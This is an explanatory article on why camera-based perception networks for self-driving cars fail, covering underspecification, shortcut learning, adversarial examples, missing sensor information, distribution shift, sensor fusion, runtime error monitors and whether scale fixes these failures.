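| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

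If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet copies would differ by about 11 points on pixelated images and half a point on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images also poorly predicted its score on corrupted ones, so a developer could not use the ordinary test to pick the most robust copy.

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification, meaning that many different networks fit the training data equally well and the data do not determine which one training will produce. They found the same effect in ten networks that grade diabetic eye disease. Two of these networks had nearly the same relation between confidence scores and actual outcomes on images from familiar camera types, but clearly different relations on images from a camera type missing from the training data.

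Developers can train several copies of a network, test them all under difficult conditions and keep the best. But the average copy loses 56 points on pixelated images, and choosing the best would recover perhaps only five of them.

### When a network learns the wrong cue

A network can also learn to rely on a cue that happens to accompany the object. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a learned rule a shortcut if it works on test images that resemble the training data but fails on others. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so its accuracy fell to chance when the team moved the objects. Every label was correct, and more images with the same arrangement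 would not have helped.

They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Street scenes contain similar cues. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a guitar to a picture of a monkey made a network detect a person.

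Enlarging a dataset does not remove a shortcut if the proportions stay the same. Suppose 99.9% of the cows in a dataset stand on grass and the rest on beaches. With ten times as many images, there would be ten times as many cows on beaches, but they would still be one cow in a thousand and have the same small weight in the average loss. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that shortcuts persist even when datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

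More varied data can remove a shortcut if developers can record the object without the cue. Photographs of cows on beaches and of empty meadows make grass a less reliable sign of a cow. But developers have to know about the cue, or collect data from enough different places to break the link between cue and object by chance.

Varied data may not stop a network from relying on a cue that contains information the object's own pixels lack. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions. A doctor may have based the mark on something the photograph does not show, such as the patient's history. The ink therefore improves predictions in every clinic that marks lesions, and data from more such clinics would reinforce the shortcut. The developer has to remove the ink or photograph the skin before anyone marks it.

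A different network design can sometimes prevent such failures. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned the positions of the stars and moons.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered to mislead a network. The alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, can be hard to see because it consists of thousands of tiny changes that all push the network's output in the same direction. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The usual test lets an attacker change each number by up to 8/255 of its range, about 3%.

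Suppose a network gives "horse" a score of 0.95, which corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. If an attacker's best change to each of the image's 3,072 numbers lowers the log-odds by only 0.0016, changing all of them lowers the log-odds by 4.9, and the score falls to 0.12. The attacker works out whether to raise or lower each number with the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the weights.

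The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack each training image and train the network on the altered version with the original label. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled the results of 186 such networks from RobustBench, a public ranking. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. These are the most robust networks on three datasets:

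| Dataset | Largest change allowed | Robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, so either progress has slowed or developers have stopped submitting their networks. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, where the defended ImageNet networks scored an average of 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

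Extra data has improved robustness, but the gains have been small for the amount added. In theory, robustness can require far more examples than ordinary accuracy, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, so researchers generate more. Earlier teams used up to 50 million generated images, and the best network reached a robust accuracy of 71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised this to 74% with 300 million. They also used more computation, so the extra images account for only part of the three-point gain.

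Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted curves level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. People also scored about 90% in a small test, because the attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that its label no longer fitted. Part of the ceiling is therefore a flaw in the benchmark. But the team estimates that reaching the human level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

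These tests let the attacker alter every pixel, which would be difficult on a road without access to the camera's output. Shafiee and colleagues think attacks are more realistic if they need no access to the car's network. In such an attack, the attacker develops an image that fools several other networks, then tries it on the car.

### What the sensor did not record

In strong glare, part of a camera image can be pure white whether or not a pedestrian is there. Suppose one in 1,000 such patches hides a pedestrian. Even if annotators used another sensor to label every patch correctly, the network would learn to give each one a pedestrian probability of 0.001. A million more labelled patches would make that estimate more precise, but wouldn't help the network distinguish the patches that hide a pedestrian from those that don't.

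Distance removes information more gradually. In images from KITTI's cameras, a pedestrian 100 metres away is only about 12 pixels tall. When a pedestrian walks behind a van, a network with a memory may be able to keep track of them using earlier frames. If the pedestrian was already behind the van when the car arrived, no earlier frame shows them.

### When the world changes

Before electric scooters became common, a dataset could include every kind of road user in a city and label all of them correctly. That dataset became incomplete when the scooters arrived. A fixed test set from the same period doesn't reveal the gap, because it contains no scooters and a model's score on it stays the same however many appear on the street.

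New data can fix this problem, but only after someone notices the change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore calls for monitoring over different periods, to catch both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot. Slow changes take many observations to detect. If the share of unfamiliar scenes rises from 1% to 1.2%, the increase is hard to distinguish from chance in 10,000 independent scenes but obvious in 100,000.

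### Adding other sensors

A second type of sensor can record what the first misses. Lidar and far-infrared cameras, for example, work in the dark. If a camera system misses 5% of pedestrians and a lidar system misses 10%, and their misses are independent, only 0.5% of pedestrians are missed by both.

Bad weather makes the misses less independent. Fog hides objects from cameras, and Shafiee and colleagues warn that rain, snow and fog also make reliable lidar data hard to obtain. If each system misses half the pedestrians in fog, both could miss the same quarter of them, 50 times the average figure.

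Engineers can combine the sensors' data inside one network or give each sensor its own network and combine the results. Separate networks make it less likely that a pattern designed to fool the camera network will also affect the other. But each network needs labelled data, and if annotators left the same objects out of both datasets, both networks may miss them.

### Do monitors catch the errors?

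A runtime monitor is software that checks, while the car is driving, whether the perception network can be trusted. The network's own scores are a poor basis for this check. Abrecht and colleagues explain that the usual scores are based on the assumption that every object belongs to a known class, and become less reliable on unfamiliar data. The network may also produce no score at all for an object it misses.

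Some monitors therefore use the network's internal activity. *TRIM* (2026) uses statistics of a three-dimensional detector's activity over time, and *LFA* (2026) uses features from the layers of a two-dimensional detector. Developers train these monitors on labelled examples of the detector's misses, so the monitors' training data can have the same gaps as the detector's.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested simpler monitors that predict errors from the conditions, including weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and blur. The detector was YOLOv5, and an error meant that it had missed an object. The monitors learned from 6,127 street images, and the team tested them on about 2,300 others from conditions in which the detector was supposed to be reliable. These rates are calculated from the published results:

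| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of error-free images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 35% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 40% |
| Neural network | 7% | 9% |
| Fuzzy rules (the team's own) | 4% | 2.5% |

The rates are approximate because the published results imply different numbers of detector errors for different monitors, although all five should have been tested on the same images. None of the trained monitors did clearly better than chance. Salvi and colleagues argue that their own monitor could add little because they had already excluded the worst conditions, but the detector still missed something in about 40% of the remaining images.

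The team also separately counted the most dangerous misses, in which the detector missed a stopped car directly ahead. Their monitor caught none of about 11. The neural network caught about 11 of 13, but it also flagged 77% of the other images. The team acknowledges that a monitor's accuracy depends heavily on the quality and amount of its training data. Monitors that use the image or the detector's internal state have more information and may do better.

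### What should the car do after an alarm?

A car can respond to an alarm by slowing down, handing over to a person or stopping. At ten images a second, a monitor that flags 2.5% of error-free images would raise a false alarm about every four seconds, so the car cannot stop for each one. It could wait for several alarms in a row, but that would delay its response. In Salvi and colleagues' example, the tracking software drops a stopped car after missing it in nine images in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. That leaves 1.4 seconds from the first miss to respond.

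A car can slow down in poor visibility without catching individual errors, but it has to recognise that its detection range has shrunk. In the wet-road example from Vassilev and colleagues, if fog halves the distance at which the car can detect a stop sign, from about 50 metres to 25, the highest speed from which it can stop in time falls from about 48 km/h to 32.

### Would larger models and datasets remove these failures?

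There is good evidence that scale helps with corrupted images and unusual settings. BiT, which was trained on far more images than ResNet-50, was 36 points more accurate on pixelated images and 26 points more accurate on objects in unusual settings. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 51% of those objects, compared with 25% for two copies of BiT. However, BiT is also a larger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. D'Amour and colleagues cite other studies in which increasing both data and model size improved robustness across a wide range of tests.

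Scale did not remove underspecification. The BiT copies varied more than the ResNet copies on images with altered contrast, even though they all started from the same pretrained weights and so had less opportunity to differ. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that underspecification may account for a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow.

The case for scale is weaker for adversarial examples, given the billionfold increase in computation that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate. It does not apply when glare has turned a camera image white. For new objects, Vassilev and colleagues say the only known approach is to train on large amounts of data from every possible road condition, but they doubt that complete coverage is achievable. A car may not need complete coverage if it fails less often than a human driver. But Vassilev and colleagues also point out that people can handle road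 conditions they have never met, and that AI models are far less able to do so.
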